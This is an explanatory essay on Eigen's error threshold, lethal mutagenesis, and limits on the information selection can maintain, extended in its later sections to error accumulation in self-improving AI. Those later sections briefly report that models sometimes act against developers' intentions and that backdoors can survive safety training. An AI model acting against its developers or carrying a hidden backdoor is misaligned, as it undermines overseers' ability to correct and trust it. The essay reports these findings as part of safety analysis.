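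Herr, Ogawa and colleagues (2011) measured how much proofreading and repair each reduce yeast's mutation rate in *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast*. Disabling the proofreading of one of yeast's main copying enzymes raised the mutation rate 163-fold on average in strains that already lacked a key repair protein. Disabling that repair protein raised it 157-fold in strains that already lacked the proofreading. Each stage therefore catches more than 99 per cent of the errors that reach it. If the two stages act one after the other, only about one error in 25,000 survives both, which increases the maximum length in Eigen's formula about 25,000-fold.

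Both stages compare the new strand with the old one and correct differences whether or not they would be harmful. Once both strands carry a harmful letter, there is no mismatch to detect.

Most RNA viruses have no proofreading. *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice* puts their error rate at between one letter in 1,000 and one in 100,000, the highest of any replicators in nature. Their genomes are correspondingly short. Poliovirus has about 7,400 letters. Coronaviruses have about 30,000, and they carry an enzyme that removes wrongly copied letters from the end of a growing RNA strand.

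The link between the enzyme and the long genome is plausible, but not all coronaviruses are right at the threshold. When Lance Eckerle and colleagues disabled the enzyme in the virus that causes SARS, its mutation rate rose about 20-fold, but it still grew in cell culture. In 2024 Mary Petrone and colleagues also described an exception to the pattern, an RNA virus with a genome of about 40,000 letters and no known means of correcting errors.

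### What the formula assumes

Eigen's simplest model has one fit sequence, and all others are equally unfit. On a fitness landscape, a map of all possible sequences with fitness as height, this is a single spike on a plain. Each error in copying the fit sequence means one fewer copy of it, whereas an error in copying a mutant produces another mutant of the same fitness. Bull and colleagues conclude that an error threshold exists only where mutation harms some genotypes more than others in this way.

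The result is different on a smooth slope, where each wrong letter lowers fitness by, for example, 1 per cent, however many others are wrong. Selection then acts on each position separately. If μ = 0.0001, the reasoning behind Haldane's formula implies that about 1 per cent of the population has the wrong letter at any given position. A sequence of 10,000 letters therefore has about 100 errors on average, and a perfect copy practically never occurs. But the average sequence is still 99 per cent correct, and adding more letters would not change that. Eigen's formula, with σ = 1.01 for the master's advantage over its nearest neighbours, would have given a limit of about 100 letters. On this slope, selection can keep the sequence mostly correct at any length, provided μ is small enough compared with the harm from a single wrong letter.

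A threshold can return if the slope ends in a floor, where further mutations do no more damage. Individuals on the floor have the same advantage as the mutants in Eigen's model. Landscapes with several steps can have several thresholds. Bull and colleagues worked through an example with 40 positions, in which fitness fell in steps as mutations accumulated. As they raised the mutation rate, the population first lost the perfect sequence and settled on the step with 5 to 14 mutations, skipping the fitter but narrower step with 1 to 4. At a still higher rate, it moved to the step with 15 to 31.

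The derivation also ignores back mutation, the chance that an error restores the master. If back mutation can happen, the master never vanishes, so strictly speaking there is no threshold. This seldom matters in practice for long sequences. At μ = 0.01, a variant with one wrong letter restores the original in about one copy in 300, and a variant with two wrong letters in about one in 90,000. As the rate of back mutation approaches zero, the population's behavior approaches that of the simple model.

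Neutral mutations matter more. If a fraction λ of mutations has no effect, only the remaining 1 - λ count as errors, and the limit becomes

L < ln(σ)/(μ(1 - λ)).

With σ = 10, μ = 0.01 and half of all mutations neutral, the limit rises from 230 letters to 460. The population then keeps the master's function, but not its exact sequence. If every mutation were lethal, no mutants would survive to displace the master, although mutation could still wipe out the population.

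Eigen's model leaves out chance events and recombination. In a finite population, Muller's ratchet can eliminate the master sequence even below the threshold. Above the threshold, the master is lost much faster because selection works against it. Recombination can raise or lower the threshold. Masters are rare near the threshold, so most exchange segments with mutants and produce faulty offspring, which makes the master easier to lose. But exchanges between mutants can also recreate the master.

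### Survival of the flattest

If mutation harms some genotypes less than others, a slow replicator can beat a fast one. For example, a fast type might leave three offspring but die from any mutation, while a slow type leaves two but half of its mutations are harmless and the other half lethal. If M is the average number of mutations per genome, the fast type leaves 3 × e^(-M) surviving offspring and the slow type leaves 2 × e^(-M/2).

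| Mutations per genome, M | Fast type | Slow type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.46 | 1.81 |
| 0.81 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 1.2 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The fast type wins when M is below 0.81, and the slow type wins when M is above it. On a fitness landscape, the fast type occupies a high, narrow peak and the slow type a lower, broader one. The physicist Claus Wilke and colleagues called the slow type's win "survival of the flattest".

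Wilke and colleagues demonstrated it with digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a larger program. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), they evolved two populations from each of 40 different ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the most common program from the high-mutation population. They then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the rate was high enough, because more of its mutated copies still worked.

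*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* treats Eigen's threshold as a special case of survival of the flattest. The master sequence has the higher fitness, but its mutants lose no fitness through further mutation. Past the threshold, natural selection favors the mutants because they leave more working descendants.

### Extinction through too much mutation

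Biologists call the loss of the master above the threshold an error catastrophe, but despite the name, the population can survive it. In the example of the fast and slow types, the fast type loses the competition when M passes 0.81, but the slow type keeps growing until M reaches about 1.39. Beyond that point, the slow type leaves fewer than one working offspring and the population dies out. The two limits differ because the error threshold depends on how well the types do relative to each other, while extinction depends on how many working offspring they leave in absolute terms.

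A population can also die out before it reaches an error catastrophe. If the slow type had left only 1.2 offspring, the fast type would have outcompeted it at every value of M up to 1.10. The population would then have died out because the fast type could no longer replace its numbers.

James Bull, Rafael Sanjuán and Wilke worked out the condition for viruses in *Theory of lethal mutagenesis for viruses* (2007). Lethal mutagenesis means killing a viral population by raising its mutation rate. It is certain to succeed, they showed, if every viral genotype produces on average fewer than one offspring that goes on to infect a new cell. Suppose that a virus without harmful mutations would infect R new cells. If the share of offspring that escape new harmful mutations is e^(-U), extinction requires

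R × e^(-U) < 1, or U > ln(R).

This looks like Eigen's condition, but R is an absolute number and depends on the surroundings as well as on the virus. A virus that would infect ten new cells dies out when U exceeds 2.3. If the immune system or another drug cuts R to two, a U of 0.7 is enough to eliminate it. A doctor therefore cannot predict from the mutation rate alone whether a treatment will work. The New York Times (2010) describes an experiment by Esteban Domingo and colleagues that fits this reasoning. They slowed the growth of foot-and-mouth virus with one drug before adding a second that caused mutations, and the virus disappeared much faster than with the second drug alone.

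The theory also predicts that genome sequences will not show whether a large population is heading for extinction. Its genetic make-up changes in the same way whether its numbers are falling or steady, so there is no runaway build-up of mutations. Infectivity is a more informative measure. According to *Mutation Induced Extinction in Finite Populations*, in experiments on at least three viruses, the amount of viral genetic material near the critical mutation rate kept rising for a while as infectivity fell. The cells were still producing genomes, but many of the genomes had lethal mutations.

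Higher mutation rates can favour viruses whose genomes are more robust to mutation, and this might protect them from extinction. O'Dea, Keller and Wilke (2010) modelled this in *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?* and found that the robustness that evolves is unlikely to greatly raise the mutation rate at which extinction becomes certain.

### Experiments on poliovirus, phage T7 and yeast

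The antiviral drug ribavirin resembles one of the building blocks of RNA. A virus builds it into new genomes by mistake, and because it can pair with either C or U, it causes errors the next time the genome is copied. In 2001 Shane Crotty and colleagues grew poliovirus in human cells with the drug. At the highest dose, the number of mutations rose 9.7-fold, to about 15 per genome, and a given amount of viral RNA was 99.3 per cent less infectious after a single round of infection. They presented this as a direct demonstration of error catastrophe.

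The experiment demonstrated lethal mutagenesis, but a single round leaves no time for one type to displace another. The drug added about 13 or 14 mutations to each genome, and lethal mutations may explain most of the loss. If 37 per cent of mutations are lethal, close to the 40 per cent that Sanjuán's group found in vesicular stomatitis virus, about 0.7 per cent of genomes would carry no lethal mutations. At lower doses, infectivity fell faster than this calculation predicts. *Pushing viruses over the error threshold*, on virology.ws, gives about 30 per cent at two mutations per genome and almost nothing at seven. The calculation therefore only partly explains the loss, but the result does not require Eigen's threshold.

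A change to one amino acid in poliovirus's copying enzyme can make the virus resistant to ribavirin. The altered enzyme makes fewer errors, even without the drug. The virologist Raul Andino told The New York Times that such enzymes "take more time at each step". But the more accurate virus was less fit and less virulent in mice.

An experiment on T7, a DNA virus that infects bacteria, went against the theory. Rachael Springman and colleagues (2010) grew a large population with a chemical that caused about four non-lethal mutations per genome in each generation, at least a hundred times the normal rate. They knew enough about the virus to predict how far its fitness should fall, but after 200 generations it was replicating 90 per cent faster than its ancestors.

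The viruses still carried a mutational load, with an average of 245 mutations per genome, and each infected cell released about 80 per cent fewer viruses than before. But 28 mutations had become common, most of them probably beneficial, and they more than made up for the damage. The quasispecies model leaves out beneficial mutations because it starts with a population that already contains the best sequence. When beneficial mutations are still possible, a high mutation rate produces more of them but also more harmful ones, and theory alone does not show which effect is larger.

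This uncertainty matters for treatment because a dose too small to kill a virus might help it adapt. *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* reviews mutagenic drugs that have nevertheless reached patients, including molnupiravir, which doctors have used against COVID-19. In 2023 Theo Sanderson and colleagues found the drug's characteristic pattern of mutations in coronavirus genomes from several countries, including small clusters that suggested some heavily mutated viruses had spread between people.

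Herr and colleagues tested how much mutation yeast cells can survive. In yeast with a single copy of each gene, they made 21 different changes to the proofreading part of a DNA-copying enzyme. As long as mismatch repair worked, all the mutants formed colonies, even at mutation rates 25 to 50 times normal. When they also deleted a repair gene, strains with mild proofreading defects survived, but the four with the strongest mutator effects formed fewer than one colony per 100,000 cells.

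Herr and colleagues compared 62 yeast strains and placed the limit at about one inactivating mutation per thousand copies of a gene at each cell division, more than 1,000 times the normal rate. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so a cell at the limit loses about six per division, of which one on average is essential. Herr and colleagues call this an error threshold, but the numbers fit an extinction threshold. Each division produces two cells, and if each has one lethal mutation on average, a fraction e^(-1), or 37 per cent, will have none. That leaves 0.74 viable cells per division, too few to sustain a colony. Yeast and mouse cells with two copies of each gene can tolerate rates about 10,000 times normal, since a working copy usually compensates for a broken one.

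A few colonies grew where none were expected, and Herr and colleagues isolated 113 such colonies in a large screen. About a third had acquired a second change in the same copying enzyme that made it more accurate again, in some cases as accurate as normal. The rest had mutations elsewhere in the genome, probably in other genes that affect copying accuracy.

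## How much information selection can maintain

Eigen's formula gives the maximum length of genomes that copy themselves without sex. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and sexual reproduction reshuffles them every generation, so how much of it selection can protect from mutation is less obvious. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) calculated that mammals can maintain at most 25 megabytes of useful genetic information. A simulation soon contradicted this figure, because his argument had overlooked the effects of sexual reproduction.

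### The 25-megabyte argument

Yudkowsky began with the rule "one mutation, one death", which is another form of Haldane's load. Under this rule, each new harmful mutation, however mild, leads to one death on average. He inferred that an unimportant DNA letter takes as much selection to maintain as an important one.

Yudkowsky then estimated how much selection a species can bear. If two parents have 16 children and the population stays the same size, two of the 16 survive to reproduce. Selection has then halved the number of candidates three times, which is three bits, because one bit rules out half the possibilities. He put mammals at about one bit per generation, as if each pair had four children and the fitter two survived. Many mammals have more young than that, but luck decides many of the deaths. The figure goes back to Kimura's 1961 paper *Natural selection as the process of accumulating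 genetic information in adaptive evolution*, which put the maximum at one bit per generation for a population that doubles each time. The limit applies to the species as a whole, not to each animal.

Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation. If selection can remove only about one error per generation, no more than about 100 million letters can be useful, which is about 3 per cent of the human genome. The rest would have to be junk, meaning DNA whose exact sequence makes no difference to fitness. Each letter carries two bits because there are four possible letters, so the useful part could hold at most about 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

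In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a genome could be far longer if it were written in an error-correcting code, which stores information redundantly so that a reader can work out the damaged parts from the intact ones. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that no such code had ever evolved.

### What the simulations found

Yudkowsky also wrote a short program to check the result. In the simulation, parents mated at random, each pair had four children with a random mixture of the parents' genes, and the fitter half of the population survived. With a mutation rate of one in ten, the population maintained about 20 useful bits, rather than the 10 he had expected.

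The computer engineer Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and tried a range of mutation rates, with 1,000 individuals and genomes of 1,000 bits. The number of useful bits was inversely proportional to the square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadrupled the capacity, whereas Yudkowsky's argument implied that it would only double. At a rate of 0.005 per bit, about 947 of the 1,000 bits stayed correct, although the argument implied a limit of 200. Longer runs gave much the same results, and a population of 100 maintained about a third fewer bits but followed the same pattern.

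Another commenter removed sexual reproduction from the program. The population then maintained only about a third as much information, and the simple relationship Yudkowsky had expected reappeared. His figure would have been roughly right for an asexual mammal, since Eigen's formula gives about 69 million letters if the master sequence has a twofold advantage.

Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and withdrew the 25-megabyte figure. He still thought some limit exists, as the evolutionary biologist George Williams had argued in 1966, and he noted that the Human Genome Project had found only about 25,000 genes. The gene count is weak evidence because it covers only protein-coding DNA, and the dispute was mostly about the rest, some of which controls when and where genes are active.

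### How one death removes many mutations

In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky traced the mistake to the assumption that each death removes only one mutation, although individuals with many mutations are the most likely to die. Wei Dai gave the example of two parents who each have 100 good genes and 100 bad ones. Shuffling their genes might produce two children with 90 bad genes and two with 110. If the two with 110 die, the average number of bad genes falls from 100 to 90 in one generation.

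The same reasoning explains the inverse square. Suppose that the members of a population have N harmful mutations on average. If sex shuffles the mutations at random, the number per individual has a standard deviation of about √N, and removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about 0.8√N. New mutations raise it by U per generation. The two balance when

0.8√N = U, or N ≈ 1.6U².

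In Wei Dai's simulation with a mutation rate of 0.005, each genome acquired about five new mutations per generation, so it should have had about 40 wrong bits. The genomes had 53, which is reasonably close for such a rough calculation.

For a genome with L useful sites and a mutation rate of μ per site, U is μL. The share of sites with a harmful mutation is N/L, or about 1.6μ²L, which remains small as long as L is well below 1/μ². At the mammalian rate, 1/μ² is 10^16, millions of times the length of the human genome. Even if every site in the human genome were useful, each copy would acquire about 30 harmful mutations per generation, and selection of this kind could hold the average at about 1,400 harmful mutations across 3 billion sites.

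This works only because recombination keeps restoring the variation that selection removes. Without sex, offspring are near-copies of a few successful parents, so most differences between them come from new mutations, which lower average fitness. Recombination creates differences by shuffling existing genes, which doesn't lower the average. It also combines beneficial mutations from separate lineages, as Neher, Shraiman and Fisher (2011) note in *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations*.

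But the calculation overestimates how much information selection can maintain, because it assumes that the less fit half of the population always dies. In nature, many of the fittest die by accident.

### MacKay's result and Worden's objection

The physicist David MacKay had already found a similar advantage in a 1999 model, which *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) describes and disputes. Each genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in every generation, and the fitter half survives. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains about one bit per generation. With recombination, it gains on the order of √G bits.

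Genomes of 10,000 bits set at random have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so the fitter half averages about 5,040. Recombination then restores most of the spread, and selection can gain about as much again in the next round. For a genome of 100 million bits, the gain would be thousands of bits per generation.

Robert Worden had published a much lower limit in 1995. He argued that if each pair has n offspring, a species gains at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation, with or without sex. Yudkowsky's figure of three bits for 16 children came from this limit. Worden concedes that his proof was not rigorous, but maintains that MacKay's model does not apply to any real species.

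Worden and MacKay disagree partly about what to count. Worden measures how precisely selection has specified a species' visible traits. For example, a species that is half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed gains one bit if it becomes entirely blue-eyed. MacKay counts the good bits in a genome, and Worden objects that nobody could tell which bits those are by looking at the genome.

A puzzle by Wei Dai shows how much the two measures can differ. A student must guess the answers to 100 true-or-false questions, and a friend who knows the answers can send a single bit. If the friend reveals the answer to one question, the student's expected score rises from 50 to 50.5. If the friend instead reveals whether true or false is the more common answer, and the student gives that answer to every question, the expected score rises to about 54, a gain of about four correct answers from one bit.

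Worden mainly objects to the assumption that fitness is a sum. A cell's chemistry depends on chains of reactions, each with its own enzyme, and if one enzyme fails, the whole chain stops. Fitness is therefore more like a product than a sum. But this alone does not remove the advantage of sex, because when the less fit half dies, only the ranking matters, and an individual with fewer equally harmful mutations ranks higher whether their effects add or multiply. The objection is stronger when a change is good in one genome and bad in another, because recombination then breaks up combinations that worked.

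Worden also gives the example of an organ that needs 40 bits of new design and evolves in ten stages. Each stage raises fitness by 2 per cent and takes about 130 generations to spread, so the species gains only 0.03 bits per generation. In this example, each stage must wait for the one before. That may be true of an eye, but recombination helps most when many independent improvements can spread at the same time. We can't learn from either model how often improvements are independent in real organisms.

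### Information spread across many sites

In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), the computer scientist Chris Watkins avoided the problem of counting good bits by asking how long a message a breeder could write into a genome. Watkins imagined a geneticist in prison who breeds fruit flies, choosing which ones reproduce, and eventually releases them. A colleague outside catches one fly, reads its genome and decodes the message. The colleague is allowed only one fly because every fly should carry the whole message, just as every member of a species carries the instructions for building a member of that species.

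If selection keeps a short genome almost free of errors, it can maintain at most about 0.69/u bits, where u is the mutation rate per site. This is essentially Eigen's limit. With sex and a much longer genome, the maximum is about 0.115/u². At a mutation rate of one in a thousand, that is 115,000 bits instead of about 690. Each site in the long genome is only slightly more likely than chance to have the right value, but together the sites specify a great deal. Watkins compares this to an error-correcting code, so evolution may use a version of Aaronson's loophole after all.

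Without sex, the maximum information that selection can maintain is on the order of log(N)/u, where N is the population size and u is the mutation rate, however strong the selection. An asexual population would have to be impossibly large to match a sexual one of a few hundred. These are upper limits. According to Watkins's *Precision of adaptation*, a species can use the extra capacity that sex provides only if its genome spreads information in this way.

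Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) derived a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They define information as how far selection shifts the outcome of evolution from what mutation and chance would have produced. The information gained per generation cannot exceed the population size, N, multiplied by the cost of selection, which measures how much relative fitness varies between individuals. (The limit doubles if selection acts on both parents.) This limit can be N times higher than Kimura's and Worden's, but a population approaches it only when selection on each site is weak.

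Strong selection is wasteful because much of it only makes a variant spread faster, without changing the final result. In the extreme case, a new variant could take over in one generation if only its carriers reproduced, but the population would gain only one bit per unit of selection cost.

Hledík and his co-authors give no equally general limit on how much information selection can maintain, but they simulated an example. A population of 40 had 1,000 sites, free recombination and a 1 per cent advantage for the better version of each site. Selection was so weak that the better version was present only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. Together the sites still held 88 bits. The same cost of selection would have maintained fewer than two bits under their formula for strong selection. Populations without recombination maintained less information at every level of this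 cost.

They conclude that Haldane's and Eigen's limits are relevant mainly to asexual populations. Nobody yet knows how much information the human genome contains. Less than 15 per cent of the genome is under detectable selection, but the rest could hold a good deal of information spread thinly over many sites.

### Combining improvements in software

Programmers often improve separate copies of a program and then merge the changes, which version-control tools can do automatically when the edits affect different lines. But a form of Worden's objection applies to software too. If one programmer renames a function and another adds a call to it under the old name, each version works alone but the merged program crashes.

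*Mendel Gödel Machine*, from August 2026, describes a system that combines improvements without merging code. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of agents. An agent can learn from a single failed task, or compare its work on two tasks to find a recurring weakness. It can also compare its work on a task with that of an agent from another lineage, then change its own code to adopt whatever the other agent did better.

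These comparisons narrow down where a fault might be. If an agent fails two tasks for the same reason, the fault is probably in something both tasks require. If an agent from another lineage succeeds at a task the first one failed, the fault is most likely in something that differs between the two agents.

The researchers tested the system against HGM, an earlier method that learns from one failure at a time. Both methods used the same language model and starting agent, and each had 200 task evaluations and 24 self-modifications. The table gives the share of programming tasks solved. For the last two rows, the researchers took the agents that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them without further changes.

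| Test | Starting agent | HGM | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Polyglot score fell from 93.2 to 74.6 per cent when the researchers removed the comparison between lineages, and to 79.7 per cent when they instead removed the comparison between tasks. Both comparisons seem to help, but the experiments were expensive and the researchers could repeat few of them. On SWE-bench Verified, the five-point lead over HGM amounts to three tasks out of 60.

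The paper's mathematical analysis uses a model much like MacKay's, in which each part of an agent is independently right or wrong, though the researchers acknowledge that real scaffolds are more complicated. MacKay's populations improve because random shuffling produces many combinations and selection discards the worse half. But the Mendel Gödel Machine has only 24 modifications, so its gain depends much more on the agent's ability to work out which differences matter.

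## The argument that errors per step could cap self-improvement

Yampolskiy made the argument in two sentences, in a list of obstacles to self-improving software. He wrote that bugs that do not hurt a system's performance are very hard to detect, so they may pass from version to version and build on one another. Once enough accumulate, the software may malfunction, misjudge the quality of its successors or break down completely. He cited his own 2013 paper for the point and offered no formula or experiment to support it.

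In biological terms, such bugs resemble mutations below the drift barrier, each too mild for selection to remove reliably. They can limit self-improvement only if they are harmless individually but harmful together. For example, one version of an agent might drop the time limit on its web requests because no request has ever reached it, and a later version might start using a service that sometimes fails to respond. Each change could pass its tests, but together they could leave the agent waiting indefinitely.

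Anthropic raised a related worry in 2026. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and the company thinks this behaviour could compound, becoming more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors. It treats this as one of several possible outcomes.

Few writers have applied Eigen's threshold to AI, and only informally. One example, *the singularity has an eigen limit*, is a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected as machine-written. It argues that a self-improving system can keep improving only while the information that corrects it outweighs the errors it introduces. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, could improve because the rules of the game determined who had won, regardless of the program's own predictions. A model that learns from its own output and also grades that output has no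 such check. The post concedes that Eigen's formula does not carry over, since a neural network has no letters that miscopy at a fixed rate and no master sequence. It suggests several ways to measure how much of a system's correction comes from sources it does not influence, but tests none of them.

### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Every change has some chance of doing harm.
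2. Later versions inherit the harm.
3. Testing and repair remove harm more slowly than changes add it.
4. Larger systems have more places where harm can occur.

If all four hold, a system that grows as it improves will eventually reach a size at which new damage cancels new gains.

A chance of harm matters only if it stays well above zero as systems get better, and so far it has fallen fast. The evaluator METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. According to figures cited by Anthropic, this length rose from about four minutes for a Claude model released in March 2024 to 12 hours for one released two years later. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of work, its chance of failure per minute would have dropped from 16 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. These rates count only the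 mistakes that the model did not correct in time. Even at the lower rate, it would complete a 40-hour week of work without failing only about 10 per cent of the time.

Yampolskiy gave a reason why the chance might never reach zero. He argued that a gain in one area always brings a loss in another, so no change is purely an improvement. A new version that plays better chess and worse poker is better overall only if chess matters more. This is too strong as a universal claim, since a change that stops a program from crashing may make nothing else worse. But a loss in an area that nobody measures can easily go unnoticed. Biology is little help in estimating how common such losses would be, because mutations are random and an AI system's changes are mostly designed.

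When each version is an edited copy of the last, it inherits any bugs that the edits don't remove. Yampolskiy worried that these bugs would accumulate, but he also thought that a recursively self-improving system might replace most of its code from one version to the next, and old bugs would disappear with the old code. If every version rewrote half of the program, a given bug would have about one chance in a thousand of surviving ten versions.

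However, a mistaken assumption can persist after a module is rewritten, because whoever rewrites it may repeat the same reasoning. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that agents inherit useful abilities together with the assumptions behind them. When versions shared a failure, editing the initial program led to better recovery than editing the failed one, although the size of the advantage depended on the editor. Flaws in a model's weights can also persist. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, can survive later safety training.

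The evidence is mixed on whether repair can keep up with errors. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review of that code became a bottleneck. The company estimated that automatic review of every change by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If the number of bugs per line stayed the same and review caught a third of them, eight times as much code would still let through more than five times as many bugs as before.

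That sum is only a rough guide, because lines of code are a poor measure of work and the quality of Claude's code has been rising. AI also speeds up repair. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors a thousandfold, a job the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

Yampolskiy had more theoretical reasons to doubt that testing could keep up. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial property, such as being very intelligent. He acknowledged that designers can avoid this problem by working with programs built for a specific purpose instead of arbitrary ones. But a system would still have to test its successors for intelligence above its own, and nobody knew how to do that.

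As for size, a longer sequence in Eigen's model suffers more errors because every letter has the same chance of going wrong. Computers can escape this relationship. Von Neumann proved that a reliable computer can consist of unreliable parts, provided that each part's error rate is below a certain threshold. Take a component that gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Three copies that decide by majority vote are wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. Nine copies, voting in three groups of three whose results then vote again, are wrong 0.23 per cent of the time, and with 27 copies the figure is below 0.002 per cent. (This assumes that nothing goes wrong in counting the votes.)

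A blog post, *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, concludes from such results that a self-designed AI could make its errors arbitrarily rare. Below the threshold, a larger system needs only slightly more correction than a small one. But voting works only if the copies fail independently, and three copies of a program with the same design error will all give the same wrong answer. The post acknowledges that "error" is hard to define for anything like human thought, but argues that recognising a mistaken idea is often much easier than coming up with a good one.

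Yampolskiy suggested that software able to analyse itself completely at the start might lose this ability as it became more complex. If so, growth would make errors harder to repair, as well as adding places where they could do harm.

### How small risks compound

There is a simpler argument that needs only the chance of harm per change. If a system makes n changes, and each is safe with probability 1 - ε whatever happened before, the chance that all of them are safe is

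(1 - ε)^n.

If each change is 99.9 per cent safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 changes without an error is about 37 per cent. For 10,000 changes, it is less than 0.01 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 changes would require an error rate of no more than about one in 9,500 per change.

This calculation challenges a well-known argument for runaway improvement. According to Yampolskiy, the philosopher David Chalmers reasoned by induction that if an AI can make a slightly more capable one, which can do the same in turn, the process ends in superintelligence. Chalmers assumed that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. His conclusion requires every step to succeed, but even if each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, a long enough series will probably include a failure.

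However, the formula assumes ε never changes. If each version is less likely to make an error than the last, the risks can shrink fast enough for their total to stay small. Suppose the first change has a 5 per cent chance of causing failure, and this chance falls by a fifth with every step, to 4 per cent, then 3.2, then 2.56. The sum of these risks never exceeds 25 percentage points, and the chance of never failing, however many changes follow, is about 78 per cent.

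| Chance of failure at each step | No failure in 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 5% divided by the number of the step | 86% | 77% | 69% | 0 |
| 5%, falling by a fifth each step | 80% | 78% | 78% | 78% |

A slower fall in the risk per step only postpones failure. If the risk is 5 per cent at the first step, half of that at the second, a third of it at the third and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit and failure is certain eventually. But it may take a very long time, since the chance of avoiding failure for a million steps is about 49 per cent.

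Nobody knows which of these patterns a real system would follow. METR's figures show a steep fall in failures per minute of work, but a more capable system may attempt larger changes, so its risk per change could fall more slowly or not at all. And if errors damage the part of a system that makes the changes, the risk could rise.

The formula also assumes that the risk at each step is independent of the others. Suppose instead that a change can fail only if there is a particular flaw in the way the system checks its changes, and that there is a 5 per cent chance the flaw exists. Then the chance of never failing is at least 95 per cent, however many changes the system makes. A long run of successful changes is also evidence that the flaw is absent.

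*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post announcing a technical paper on self-modifying agents, makes this distinction a design goal. It argues that each self-modification should not add a significant, independent risk to the total chance of catastrophe. The post gives this as the reason for interest in something like mathematical proof, while disclaiming any hope of absolute safety. If a sound method of proof covers every change, the remaining risk lies mostly in the method and its assumptions, so it does not multiply with the number of changes.

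### Damage against repair

Compounding the error rate over many steps assumes that a single failure is final. That is reasonable for a change that destroys the whole lineage or makes a system resist further correction, but an ordinary bug can be fixed. In the example of the ten-letter molecule, nearly every lineage eventually picks up an error, yet the original sequence survives because faulty copies leave fewer descendants.

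The threshold argument depends on this balance between damage and repair, so a small chance of harm per step does not establish it. Suppose each new version of a program adds two bugs, and its programmers find and fix a tenth of the existing bugs. The number of bugs levels off at 20, because a tenth of 20 is two. If each version adds four bugs, the number levels off at 40, so the program is worse but does not keep getting worse. Haldane's load behaves similarly, in that a higher mutation rate raises it to a new level, where it stays.

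Now suppose the programmers can fix at most three bugs per version, however many there are. They keep up if each version adds two bugs, but if each adds four, the backlog grows by one every version. So a threshold appears when the number of repairs is capped. Eigen's threshold arises similarly, where selection stops getting stronger as errors build up.

People can review only so much code in a day. Automated review can handle much more, and its limit may rise as models improve. Bugs too mild for any test to detect are never removed, so they accumulate however slowly they arrive, which is the case Yampolskiy described. But once their combined effect is large enough to matter, a test of the whole system might reveal it, even if nobody could say which bugs were responsible. His argument therefore depends heavily on the last part of his warning, that the same bugs may impair the system's judgement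 of its successors.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows how much can depend on preserving a good version of a program. Its model starts with the equations for selection and mutation that Eigen studied, but replaces random mutation with a branching tree of programs, each of which designs its own successors. People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants. Harris calls this allocation the program's "fitness", although it may differ from the program's true quality.

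Without further assumptions, fitness in this model can fall to zero. The simplest example is a single line of programs in which each designs a slightly worse one. Harris proved that the population's average fitness instead converges on the highest value that any program in the tree can reach or approach if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, however small, of leaving a locked copy, which produces only exact copies of itself.

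A locked program copies itself perfectly, so its length does not matter. Eigen's master sequence lacks this protection because its copies are as error-prone as the original. The result does not establish how long convergence takes, and it does not hold when fitness is unlimited. In that case, new programs can keep overtaking the locked ones even though a large share of the new programs' successors are useless.

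### Von Neumann's critical size

Eigen's threshold sets a maximum error rate. Altenberg (2019), in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, quotes a 1977 passage in which Eigen and Schuster wrote that evolution is fastest at the threshold, just before accumulated information is lost. If something similar were true of software, a developer who cared only about the speed of improvement would have a reason to work close to the limit.

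In the late 1940s, von Neumann was puzzled that machines generally make things simpler than themselves, while living things produce offspring as complex as their parents and, over time, more complex ones. He called this quality "complication", meaning the difficulty of what an automaton can do, and admitted that he could not define it exactly. He argued that an automaton needs a minimum number of parts, its critical size, to build others as complex as itself or more so, and that below this size it can build only simpler ones.

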